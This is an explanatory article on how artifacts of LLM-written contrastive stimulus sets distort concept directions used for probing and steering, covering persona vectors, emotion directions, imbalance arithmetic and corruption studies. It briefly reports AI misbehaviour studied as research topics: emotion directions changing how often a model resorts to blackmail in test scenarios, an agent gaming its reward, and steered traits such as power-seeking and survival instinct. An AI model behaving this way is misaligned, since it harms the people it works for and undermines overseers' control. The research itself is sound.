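# Artifacts of contrastive stimulus sets written by language models

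## How a language model writes a contrastive stimulus set

Interpretability researchers study how language models represent concepts such as fear or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). At each layer, a model computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). A common working hypothesis is that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, so that texts about frightened people shift the activations one way and texts about people at ease shift them the opposite way. To find a concept's direction, researchers compare a model's activations on texts that show the concept with its activations on texts that do not.

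People used to write these texts by hand, sometimes using only a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", an example that *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites from the first work on the method. Now a language model often writes them from a short description of the concept. This is fast and very cheap, but the model has its own style, with regularities of wording, form and content that don't come from the concept. Some of that style can end up in the direction, and experiments so far disagree about how much damage it does.

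### From texts to a direction

A contrastive pair is two texts meant to differ only in whether, or how strongly, they show a concept. Here is an invented one for fear:

> The phone rang at two in the morning. Ana stood against the wall and held her breath until it stopped.
>
> The phone rang at two in the morning. Ana yawned, found her slippers and went to answer it.

All the texts on both sides together make up the stimulus set. The model under study reads each of them while researchers record its activations at a chosen layer. They usually take them from the residual stream, which Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe as the vector at a layer's output, the sum of what the layer received and what it computed. The researchers average over the tokens of each text, then over the texts on each side, and subtract:

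v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The concept direction v is the difference of means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation on the positive texts and μ⁻ is the average on the negative texts.

A single pair gives a poor direction because the subtraction removes the phone call, which both texts share, but keeps Ana's slippers along with her fear. Over hundreds of pairs, the slippers should average out unless the writer repeatedly gives them to the calm characters.

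Researchers then use the direction v to detect the concept or to produce it. To detect it, they take the dot product of v with the activation on a new text and treat a high value as a sign of the concept. They can also train a probe, a small classifier on activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) includes a linear probe that learns its own direction. The probe turns the dot product of this direction with the activation into a probability, and training adjusts the direction until the probabilities fit the labels. A common measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

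To make a model produce the concept, which is called steering, researchers replace the activation h at the chosen layer with h + αv while the model generates text. Here v is the concept's direction and α sets the strength. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with directions for ten personality traits and had another model rate the results from 0 to 100. The "careless" direction at α = 1 raised the carelessness rating from 2.8 to 83.8. The "self-interested" direction raised its rating only from 7.7 to 12.6, and they attribute this small change to the model's safety training.

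Language models can fill three roles in a study that uses a contrastive stimulus set. The generator writes the stimulus set, or the instructions that produce it. The subject model is the one whose activations researchers study. The judge scores texts for how strongly they show the concept. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used Claude Haiku 3.5 as generator, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as subject model and GPT-4.1-mini as judge. They chose a judge from another provider so that Haiku would not evaluate its own work.

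One model can also hold two of the roles. Text that the subject model produced itself is on-policy, and any other text is off-policy.

### Stories for the subject model to read

In the more direct of the two main recipes, the generator writes the texts and the subject model only reads them. The best-known case is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using it as both generator and subject model.

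The stimulus set combines 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", with 100 one-line topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a student who learns that a scholarship application has failed. For each combination, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories of about a paragraph each, following a character who feels the emotion. That comes to 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. The prompt instructed the model to vary the stories, mix first-person and third-person narration, and avoid repeating turns of phrase. It also banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the feeling had to come across through behaviour, bodily sensation, dialogue, thoughts and setting.

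Sonnet 4.5 then processed the stories as input. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged its activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, on the reasoning that the emotion should be apparent by then. They averaged again over all the stories for an emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions:

v(afraid) = μ(afraid) − average of μ over all 171 emotions

The stories about the other emotions serve as the texts without fear, so there is no separate set of them. Because every emotion is paired with the same 100 topics, the effects of topics such as fences and scholarships largely cancel out. Finally, the researchers removed the main components of variation that they had measured on emotionally neutral dialogues.

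Sofroniew and colleagues used the resulting directions to steer the model. Steering with "blissful" on the descriptions of some activities raised the model's preference for those activities by an average of 212 Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. They also report that the directions affect how often the model resorts to blackmail in test scenarios.

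In this recipe, the activations come from text that the generator wrote, so they reflect its writing habits. Two of the five published sample stories for "nervous" have a character wiping sweaty palms on jeans. Sweaty palms are a sign of nervousness, but the jeans look more like a stock image. If that image appears often enough in the nervous stories and seldom in the others, the direction will partly reflect it.

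Sofroniew and colleagues had a reasonable case for using stories written by the model they were studying, since they wanted text that reflects what that model associates with each emotion. They also checked where in the stories the directions respond most strongly, and found that it was generally in the passages where a character's emotion shows. They read this as evidence that the directions primarily represent emotion, while granting that some confounds from the dataset probably remain. The check rules out a direction that responds evenly to the whole style of a story. It is less able to rule out one that responds to stock gestures, because these appear in the same passages as the emotion. The argument from the model's own associations also doesn't apply when one model writes the stories and a different model is studied, which is the more common arrangement.

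Other researchers have varied this method, mostly in how they obtain the negative examples. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) give every concept an explicit opposite, on the grounds that contrasting the same concept with different opposites yields different directions. A person writes one sentence describing the contrast, for instance between an agent that works honestly towards a goal and one that games the reward. The generator then writes a shared setup and uses it to write one story for each side of the contrast. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses a shorter procedure, in which Claude Sonnet 5 receives the name of a concept and returns triples of an opening, a completion that shows the concept and a completion that does not.

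AxBench's arrangement is more suspect because its positive and negative texts differ in author as well as in concept. GPT-4o-mini writes the positive texts, which respond to an instruction and incorporate the concept. The subject model, a version of Google's Gemma 2, writes the negative texts, which are ordinary responses to other instructions. Wu and colleagues use the subject model's responses because the negatives are meant to represent how it behaves without steering, and they reuse the same negatives for every concept to save money. A direction from such a set may partly separate GPT-4o-mini's prose from Gemma's, whatever the concept.

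### Instructions for the subject model to act on

In the other main recipe, the subject model does the actual writing. Chen and colleagues introduced this recipe in *Persona Vectors* (2025) to find directions for character traits such as evil or sycophancy. Many later papers have adopted it, including one by Feng and colleagues that describes the steps.

A generator receives the name and description of a trait. It returns five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that a chat model reads before the conversation), forty questions and a scoring rubric for the judge. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait and the other tells it to suppress the trait. Feng and colleagues use half of the questions to extract the direction and the other half for validation.

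Lu and colleagues print the fairly prescriptive request that they send to the generator. They include an example pair for "impolite", with one instruction to respond harshly and another to respond politely and respectfully. They ask for five pairs of instructions, each capturing a different aspect of the trait, and for questions that cover varied situations and give the trait an opportunity to appear without openly asking for it.

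The subject model then answers the questions under both positive and negative prompts. Karny and colleagues used ten prompts and forty questions, which gave 400 responses per trait. The judge scored each response from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept responses to positive prompts that scored above 50 and responses to negative prompts that scored below 50. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in each group, and took the difference between the two group averages.

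The subject model writes all the text behind the activations, so the text is on-policy and the generator's favourite names and gestures can't enter it directly. The generator still influences the text through the instructions and the choice of questions. In an example from Karny and colleagues, Haiku's positive prompt for empathy calls for deep understanding, active listening and compassion. Its negative prompt calls for detachment, defined as keeping to the facts and dismissing the person's emotional state as irrelevant. This is one idea of what a lack of empathy looks like, and it ties coldness to factual talk. A subject model that follows both prompts will write like a counsellor for the first and like a terse report for the second, and the direction for "empathy" will probably contain some of that difference. Nothing in the responses would look wrong, because the subject model followed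 its instructions.

The questions also affect what the direction captures. Haiku's sample question for empathy concerns a close friend who has just lost a job. If most of the forty resemble it, the direction describes empathy towards people in distress and captures little of, for example, patience with a confused customer. The same generator also writes the rubric that the judge uses to filter responses, so if its portrayal of the trait is lopsided, the judge will tend to accept responses that are lopsided in the same way.

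There is some direct evidence that the way a trait is elicited affects the resulting direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared several elicitation strategies and found that all of them produced directions that work for steering, but each brought out a different facet of the trait. Their main set-up also adds another layer of generated text. They wanted directions from base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, so system prompts were of little use. They therefore used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite each prompt as a description of a character called Alex and each question as a situation he is in, and the base model continued the text.

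### Why the practice spread

The most obvious reason to have a language model write the examples is the low cost. Wu and colleagues put the cost of an AxBench example below $0.00006. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes a larger collection, Concept16K, which covers about 16,000 concepts. Each concept has 72 positive and 72 negative examples, at a reported cost of less than a cent per concept. Scherbakov and colleagues generated more than two million stories for 1,036 pairs of concepts, in five languages and ten genres, for roughly $500 in total.

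Having more stories adds breadth and also makes the resulting direction more reproducible. Scherbakov and colleagues tested how many stories a direction needs. With only 8 per pole, the direction already separated unseen stories quite well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93 depending on the subject model. But two directions from separate batches of 8 had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. With 128 stories per pole, the similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93, and for the two halves of the full set of 1,000 it was at least 0.994. Few people would write a thousand matched stories for each side of one concept by hand. The high similarity shows that chance in the sampling of stories no longer matters much, but it doesn't rule out artifacts. Both halves came from the same generators with the same prompts, so a habit present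 in both could produce equally high similarity.

For some concepts it is also hard to know what to write, as *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out about steering towards a particular word. A behaviour such as refusal has an obvious contrast, since a model can refuse a request or grant it, but a word like "bank" has no equally natural pair of responses. A generator that drafts candidates automatically saves the researcher from having to work out what to write, as well as from typing it.

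The Assistant Axis shows what becomes possible at this scale. Lu and colleagues wanted to know where a chat model's default character, the helpful assistant, sits among all the characters the model could play. They needed many directions for this, so they worked back and forth with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles and 240 traits. For the traits, they followed the Persona Vectors recipe and had a frontier model write five pairs of system prompts per trait, or 1,200 pairs in total. They then extracted trait directions from three subject models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and looked for the main axes along which the directions differ.

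Just four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among the traits in Gemma and in Qwen, and seven did so in Llama. The leading dimension ran roughly from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter, with the default assistant's typical traits at the conscientious end. This finding depended on comparing hundreds of directions, and it is hard to see how anyone would have done that with hand-written sets.

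It also makes the generator's habits matter more. In a study of one concept, a quirk of the generator spoils one direction. Here a language model helped choose the traits and wrote the instructions for them, so a quirk that recurs across many traits could shift many directions in the same way and look like structure in the subject model. Lu and colleagues suspect that their data miss some dimensions of character.

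The main loss at this speed is that people read few of the examples. Sofroniew and colleagues inspected ten random stories for each of thirty emotions, about one in 700 of the 205,200 stories. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes a pipeline in which two instances of one model write the positive and negative examples, with a new context every five examples to keep them varied. Checking that many examples by hand is impractical, so a prompted language model relabels each one, and only pairs with opposite labels stay in the set.

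## How a regularity in the text enters the direction

Because people read little of a generated stimulus set, most sets will contain regularities that nobody has noticed. Many are harmless. A regularity enters the concept direction only if it is more common on one side of the set than the other, and the damage then depends on how far it shifts the subject model's activations.

### Imbalance times effect

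Suppose that every feature of a text adds a fixed shift of its own to the activation. The activation h on a text is then a sum:

h = b + y·c + s₁·u₁ + s₂·u₂ + … + ε

The baseline b is the same for all texts. The concept's shift c is multiplied by y, which is 1 for a text that shows the concept and 0 for one that doesn't. Each style feature also has its own shift (u₁, u₂ and so on), multiplied by an s that is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The noise ε covers whatever is peculiar to a single text.

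Averaging over the positive texts turns each s into a share. If 70% of the positives have a feature, the feature adds 0.7 of its shift to their average, and the negatives work the same way. Subtracting one average from the other removes the baseline and keeps the concept's shift. Each style feature leaves behind the difference between its two shares:

v = c + (p₁⁺ − p₁⁻)·u₁ + (p₂⁺ − p₂⁻)·u₂ + … + remaining noise

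Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the shares of positive and negative texts that have the feature, and p⁺ − p⁻ is the feature's imbalance. If a generator opens every story on both sides with the weather, the imbalance is zero and the habit does not distort v. A much rarer habit distorts v somewhat if it appears on only one side. The distortion is greatest when a mannerism appears in all the positives and none of the negatives, which is a real risk when different models write the two sides, as in AxBench.

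In this example with invented numbers, the concept is fear, which shifts activations by 1.0. One style feature, a character gripping something until their knuckles turn white, shifts them by 1.5 at right angles to the concept. The generator puts white knuckles in 70% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, so the style part of v is (0.7 − 0.2) × 1.5 = 0.75. The length of v is √(1.0² + 0.75²) = 1.25, and its cosine with the concept is 1.0 / 1.25 = 0.8.

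Scaled to length 1, v has a component of 0.8 along the concept and 0.6 along the style. Leaving out the baseline and the noise, a text's score (its dot product with this direction) can take four values:

| Text (invented numbers) | Concept shift | Style shift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive with the style | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Positive without the style | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Negative with the style | 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
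| Negative without the style | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

If a person writes a positive example about fear without mentioning knuckles, it scores 0.8. A cheerful story about a rock climber gripping a hold scores 0.9, so the direction wrongly ranks it above the example about fear.

A test on fresh text from the same generator would barely reveal the problem. The direction misranks a pair only when the positive lacks the style and the negative has it, which happens in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of comparisons. The AUROC is therefore 0.94, which most researchers would find satisfactory.

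Steering with enough of the direction v to produce the full concept shift of 1.0 also produces a style shift of 0.75, half of what the gesture produces when it is actually present.

### Planted and accidental imbalances

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a topic imbalance in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten AxBench concepts, sorted the instructions into five topic groups and built two sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Their direction was the average activation for a concept minus the average over all the concept classes, which is closely related to the difference of means.

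With the skewed set, this direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so its cosine with any direction at right angles to the topic could be at most 0.53. The steering score, which runs from 0 to 2 and combines the concept's presence with fluency and relevance to the instruction, fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed set. When Xenos and colleagues deleted the topic component from the skewed direction, the score rose to 0.583. This is good evidence that the topic component caused the loss, because deleting it would not have restored the score if the problem were that examples from a single topic contain too little information about the concept.

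An imbalance this bad can also arise by accident. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes one in a task where models judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. The direction came from comparing a model's successes with its failures, but on contradiction items, success almost always meant that the model had output the label "contradiction", and failure meant that it had output "entailment". The comparison therefore yields a direction for the label, whether or not it captures any reasoning. Changing the formula is unlikely to separate two things that nearly always occur together in the data. Taking the first principal component of the activations instead of the difference of means didn't help, and steering with that version cut accuracy on entailment items to 44.2%.

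### An age direction that changed gender

In image generation, the effect is visible in the pictures themselves. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, edit pictures by steering the text encoder, the part of an image generator that turns the prompt into vectors. The language model GPT-4.1-mini writes 100 pairs of prompts for a concept such as age. The difference of means over those pairs gives a direction, and adding more or less of it to a user's prompt makes the person in the picture look older or younger.

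One example of a faulty set has pairs like "A shot of a young woman" and "A shot of a old man". If all the pairs follow this pattern, gender is as imbalanced as it can be, and its whole effect goes into the age direction. In the sample images, moving along a direction from such a set changes the person's gender as well as their age.

To remedy this, Ekin and Gandelsman instruct the generator to make the sentences in a pair identical except for the words that express the concept, and to leave out gender, race and ethnicity unless one of them is the concept. The pairs then contrast a "young person" with an "old person", with no imbalance in gender words. They also average only over the tokens for "young" and "old" instead of the whole prompt, which should weaken the influence of the rest of the sentence.

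In their sample images, the new direction changes age with much less effect on gender. They did not measure the improvement, though, and because they made both changes together, it's unclear how much each contributed. The result also depends on the language model that writes the pairs. In preliminary experiments, smaller models wrote more repetitive pairs, which weakened the remedy. Neutral wording also balances only what is in the text, so if the encoder associates "old person" with men, some gender may remain in the direction.

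### More pairs from the same generator

With a larger set, the noise in v falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of independent texts (near-duplicates count for less), but the imbalance remains. In the invented example, the measured imbalance would be 0.50 ± 0.06 with 100 texts per side and 0.50 ± 0.006 with 10,000, so the extra texts would give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

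Reducing the noise still helps. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering improved as the number of contrastive examples grew, even though the raw difference between the positive and negative averages shrank. But the benefit may level off fairly early. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how quickly directions stabilize in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets from Model-Written Evaluations. For each dataset, he computed a direction from 500 pairs and compared it with directions from random subsets of those pairs. For most datasets, 100 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.9, and 150 were enough for one above 0.95. Like the similar test by Scherbakov and colleagues, this shows only stability, because the subsets share any imbalance in the full set.

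### Random errors and patterned errors

Some examples in a generated set are garbled or do not show the intended concept. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted stimulus sets to find out how much corruption steering can withstand. They used six behaviours, including power-seeking and survival instinct, with 800 pairs for each direction. Most of their reported results are for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They measured how strongly steering shifted the model's preference between two answers on 200 test questions.

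They tried three kinds of corruption. In random corruption, strings of random characters replaced some of the texts. In mislabelling, the positive and negative texts of a pair were swapped. In coordinated corruption, pairs written for a different behaviour replaced the correct ones.

Steering mostly still worked with 10–20% bad data but could get dramatically worse beyond that. Random strings did little harm even at 40%. Mislabelling more than 20% of the data substantially harmed steering for most behaviours. Coordinated corruption had the strongest effect and could also make steering produce the other behaviour.

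Suppose a share q of the pairs is bad. Random pairs contribute nothing on average, so v becomes (1 − q)·c. Mislabelled pairs contribute −c, so v becomes (1 − 2q)·c. In both cases v gets shorter but still points along the concept. The measurements broadly match this. Random corruption left the cosine with the clean direction almost unchanged, and mislabelling had only a small effect on it. The vector's length along the clean direction fell, especially with mislabelling. A higher steering strength can make up for the lost length, as Anderson and colleagues note, and length does not affect how texts are ranked.

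With coordinated pairs, v becomes (1 − q)·c + q·d, where d is the shift for the other behaviour. This turns v away from the concept direction c, and scaling v cannot correct it. If d is as long as c and at right angles to it, the cosine between v and c is 0.97 when q is 20% and 0.83 when q is 40%.

Steering can still work after a moderate turn in the direction. When Anderson and colleagues tilted directions by chosen angles, performance got worse as the angle grew, though it varied a lot between trials. They suggest that steering works within a cone of directions. The turn may still have side effects, which they warn could go unnoticed when the intended behaviour looks much the same as before.

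Generator style is closer to coordinated corruption than to random error, because its contributions all point the same way. But the 10–20% figure is not a safe limit for style, because that figure applies only when the other 80–90% of pairs are good, and a style can affect every pair. The invented direction above, with its cosine of 0.8, is as far off as the direction from a set in which an equally strong, unrelated behaviour has replaced about 43% of the pairs.

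More data did not help much either. When Anderson and colleagues repeated some of the tests with 8,068 pairs instead of 800, the results varied less from run to run, but mislabelling and coordinated corruption still had clear effects.

They had more success with a robust estimate of the mean, which gives less weight to activations far from the rest. Their preferred version undid most of the damage from random corruption and mislabelling, and much of it when the injected behaviour was roughly opposite to the intended one. It was unreliable when the two behaviours were similar, and in one such case it moved the direction closer to the injected behaviour. A robust mean would probably do little against a style that appears in 70% of the positives, since those texts are the majority, and it might even give less weight to the 30% that lack the style.

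### What a balanced set can still get wrong

If the style occurs in every text on both sides, it cancels completely and v equals c, but a threshold for detecting the concept can still be wrong. Suppose that in the invented example the style is no longer at right angles to the concept and adds 0.6 to the score of every text that has it. Generated negatives then score 0.6 and generated positives 1.6, so the natural threshold is the midpoint, 1.1. Human-written negatives and positives without the style score 0 and 1.0. The direction still ranks these texts perfectly, but the detector misses every human-written positive because 1.0 is below the threshold.

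Steering can also depend on a feature that researchers have balanced. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) used multiple-choice questions in which the answer showing the behaviour was A as often as B. According to the formula, the letter should drop out of the direction. Yet in some datasets, steering had a very different effect when that answer was A than when it was B. The paper's hypothesis is that the directions encode such incidental factors after all. Another possibility is that the letter did drop out and the subject model responds differently to the two arrangements.

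The formula also assumes that the concept causes the same shift in every style of text, which can be badly wrong. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on affirmative sentences only, such as "The city of Paris is in France." The true and false statements were all affirmative, so there was no imbalance in form. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences from layer 4. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they mistook true statements for false ones and vice versa. Probes from the middle layers generalised well.

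The definitions in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) help to explain this reversal. Let t_A be the difference of means between true and false affirmative statements, and t_N the same difference for negated statements. Half their sum, g = (t_A + t_N)/2, is the part of the truth direction that holds for both forms. Half their difference, p = (t_A − t_N)/2, is the part that flips when the sentence contains a "not". Since t_A = g + p and t_N = g − p, a direction fitted on affirmative statements separates negated ones by

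t_A · t_N = |g|² − |p|²

This is negative whenever p is longer than g, and the direction then reverses true and false for negated statements. Poulis and colleagues found roughly this pattern using trained probes rather than differences of means. At layer 7, the part that flips accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general part for about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, and the general part dominated in the middle layers.

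Mixing affirmative and negated statements in equal numbers cancels p and leaves g, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) trained its classifiers on such a mixture. Balancing is easy with negation because researchers know both forms and can write them. The same problem arises when a generator writes every frightened character as panicking and none as going quiet, but it is harder to fix because someone must first notice that quiet fear is missing.

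## Wording that gives the concept away

Habits of wording are easier to find than missing kinds of example because a computer can count them. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show which habits current models have. Most of these habits harm a concept direction only if they appear more often on one side of the stimulus set. Vocabulary is a harder problem because words associated with a concept are more common in the texts that express it, even when the generator is not allowed to name the concept.

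### What current models overuse

Some of the best-known signs of machine writing are out of date. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) compared 18 models' responses to 112 everyday writing tasks, such as declining a discount or reporting a delay, with emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages that people wrote before ChatGPT. The median model used "delve", "tapestry" and "hope this email finds you" no more often than people did. But individual models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the highest human rate was 0.041. Roongta and colleagues caution that the age and typography of the human texts may explain part of this gap.

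In workplace chat, all 18 models varied the length of their paragraphs more than people did, and in every kind of writing they used a more varied vocabulary. Both findings contradict common beliefs about generated prose. The models also mostly stayed within the length limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the worst score for overrunning, mostly because of three replies of more than 2,100 words to a task that asked for 25 to 70, but its median reply was 28% below the upper limit. These tasks all specified a length, which a request for contrastive texts may not do.

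Stories are closer to what goes into many stimulus sets. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, took 10,272 published short stories, had a language model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five recent models. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, then answered a fixed list of questions about every story, including its own, and its answers agreed well with those of human readers on a sample. Some of the differences are large:

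| Feature of the story | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| The ending turns on inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| Bodily sensations and metaphors convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The text names emotions outright | 8% | 29% |

Word choice alone separates stories written by models from stories written by people almost perfectly. A classifier that received only the weighted frequencies of 5,000 terms scored 99.7% on this task, and 99.5% at telling all six sources apart. This is a problem for sets like AxBench, in which different models write the two sides, because a probe could learn to recognize the writer instead of the concept. These stories ran to about 5,000 words, though, and shorter texts would give a probe less evidence.

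Russell and colleagues also point out that surface markers don't last. GPT-5.4, for example, uses far fewer em dashes than earlier models. A fixed list of suspicious words therefore goes out of date quickly. *Antislop* (2025) describes how to compile a new list for each model by counting words and short phrases across many of its outputs and keeping those most over-represented relative to human text. The list depends on the kind of writing, so one drawn from a model's fiction may be of little use for its emails. For a contrastive set, comparing the positive texts with the negative ones would be more informative than comparing them with human text.

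### How a habit ends up on one side

When one generator writes both sides of a contrastive set, habits such as using em dashes should appear on both. A habit becomes a problem when it varies with the concept. A generator that contrasts politeness with rudeness may write the polite reply as three warm paragraphs and the rude one as a single line, so the direction for politeness is partly a direction for long replies. It may also put "perhaps" into humble answers but not arrogant ones, or end a story about cheating with a lesson and a story about honest work without one.

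A phrase that is equally common in both sets of texts can still affect the direction if the texts differ in length, because researchers usually average the activations over the tokens of each text first. Suppose every reply opens with the same ten-token phrase, and rude replies have 40 tokens while polite ones have 400. The phrase makes up 25% of the average for a rude reply but only 2.5% for a polite one, so 22.5% of its effect remains in the direction. Averaging from the 50th token onwards, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with their stories, would remove the phrase, but it would also remove the rude replies entirely.

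Some habits almost by definition appear more on one side of a contrast than the other. In a set that contrasts frightened characters with untroubled ones, nearly all the pounding hearts will be on the frightened side. If short stories resemble long ones in this respect, a model will also use such physical signs about twice as often as a human author would. However, Roongta and colleagues and Russell and colleagues compared models with people, not the two sides of a contrast. Their figures show which habits to look for, but not how unevenly those habits are split between the two sides of a real stimulus set.

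### Stories that may not name the emotion

The most obvious giveaway is the concept's own name. If every story for "afraid" contained that word, the direction might reflect little else. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms from the stories.

Their published samples, five stories for each of twelve emotions, show what replaced the word. In four of the five stories for "surprised", somebody's jaw goes slack or mouth hangs open. Chests appear in the samples for eight of the twelve emotions. They burn with anger, feel hollow with sadness, tighten with fear or guilt, and expand with pride or inspiration. The researchers subtract the average over all emotions, which should largely cancel the word "chest" because so many emotions share it, but is less likely to cancel "hollow" and "burn".

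Russell and colleagues' figures suggest that models tend to write this way even without a ban, since they seldom name emotions and rely heavily on the body to convey them. A ban strengthens this tendency. It is unclear how much of the emotion a reader or a simple program could still recover from the choice of words.

### Recovering emotions from averaged word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured this without using a language model to read the text. Anthropic has not released the full set of stories, so Barenholtz used an independent replication by Foluso Ogunlana. Ogunlana gave the same prompt to a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for 12 emotions and 100 topics, and also had it write neutral dialogues.

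This generator often broke the ban. Of 1,300 generated texts, Ogunlana discarded 493, almost all because they named an emotion. The final set had 709 stories, between 41 and 91 per emotion. Because some emotions lost more stories than others, the topics no longer cancel out as they did in Anthropic's design.

A static word vector is a list of numbers, here 300 of them, that represents a word by the other words that tend to occur near it in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Each word has only one vector, so "sharp" is represented the same way in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each story by averaging the vectors of all its words. Averaging discards word order, so "The dog frightened the boy" and "The boy frightened the dog" get the same result, and any emotion these averages reveal must come from the choice of words.

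Barenholtz then applied Anthropic's recipe to these averages instead of to activations, including the step that removes the main components of the neutral dialogues. Barenholtz left a quarter of the topics out of the calculation and tested the directions on the 188 stories about those topics, so a direction couldn't score well by matching topics from the stories that produced it.

A second set of directions used no stories at all. Each was the static vector for the emotion's name minus the average vector of the other eleven names, with the same components removed. Barenholtz ran the test with three published collections of word vectors:

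| Word vectors | AUROC, direction from stories | AUROC, direction from the emotion word | Right emotion out of 12, from stories | Right emotion out of 12, from the emotion word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 0.75 | 41.5% | 27.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 0.78 | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.80 | 51.1% | 31.4% |

Guessing uniformly at random would identify the correct emotion 8.3% of the time, and always choosing the most frequent emotion would be right 11.2% of the time.

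The ban removed the emotion word but left many of the words that usually occur near it. Barenholtz illustrates this with one of Anthropic's own samples for "desperate", in which a man faces arrest after losing his job and his wife. Perhaps more strikingly, a vector for "nervous" that comes from ordinary text, with no generated stories involved, can pick out many of the stories that Qwen wrote about nervous characters.

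A high AUROC on new stories from the same prompt is therefore weak evidence that a direction captures more than vocabulary, even if the generator obeyed the ban. This is also a reason to use word counts and word vectors as a routine baseline.

### How much this counts against the emotion directions

Barenholtz tested stories written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whereas Anthropic's were written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far stronger writer that may choose less predictable words. Barenholtz also had no language model's activations on the Qwen stories for comparison, so the test shows how much vocabulary can reveal but not how much a language model's activations would add.

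In another of Barenholtz's tests, language models did outperform averaged word vectors. The test used 200 short sentences that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had used to look for a "pain direction" in 25 language models. Averaged word vectors separated the painful situations from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. The gap was clearer when the comparison texts described intense positive experiences. The word vectors then reached only 0.66 to 0.71, while the directions from all 25 language models still separated the two sets.

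Sofroniew and colleagues have similar evidence for emotions. They wrote templates in which only a number changes. In one, a user mentions taking some number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain, and the dose ranges from safe to dangerous. The activations along the emotion directions changed with the dose. An average of word vectors is unlikely to explain this, and Barenholtz excludes such tests and the steering results from the criticism. The tests show that the directions respond to the meaning of a situation, but they don't rule out that the directions also respond to stock vocabulary.

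The directions also raise the probability of words that the stories were supposed to avoid. Sofroniew and colleagues calculated that the "desperate" direction most favors the output token "desperate" itself, followed by tokens such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". This could reflect a concept that goes beyond the wording of the stories, but it could also reflect word associations, since "desperate" and "bankrupt" often appear in the same passages.

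Vocabulary is partly a legitimate sign of emotion. Human readers also infer fear from shaking hands, and human writers choose words to suit the feeling. Barenholtz repeated the test on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labeled with 27 emotions, and obtained an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.82. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym, about a quarter of the total, lowered the AUROC only to between 0.78 and 0.81. Switching from generated stories to human-written text would therefore not remove the cue.

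A direction that relies on vocabulary gives wrong results when a text's words don't match the emotion in it. A medical leaflet may list sweating and a racing heart without describing anyone's fear. Conversely, a person may feel an emotion but conceal it. Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write dialogues in which a character feels one emotion but displays another, such as an employee who has lost a promotion and calmly praises the winner. The directions for the concealed emotions had very low cosine similarity with the story-based directions for the same emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues think the concealed-emotion directions represent the act of deflecting an emotion, not a hidden emotional state. Either way, a story-based direction for anger is a poor detector of anger that a speaker conceals.

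### Secret words that leak into stories

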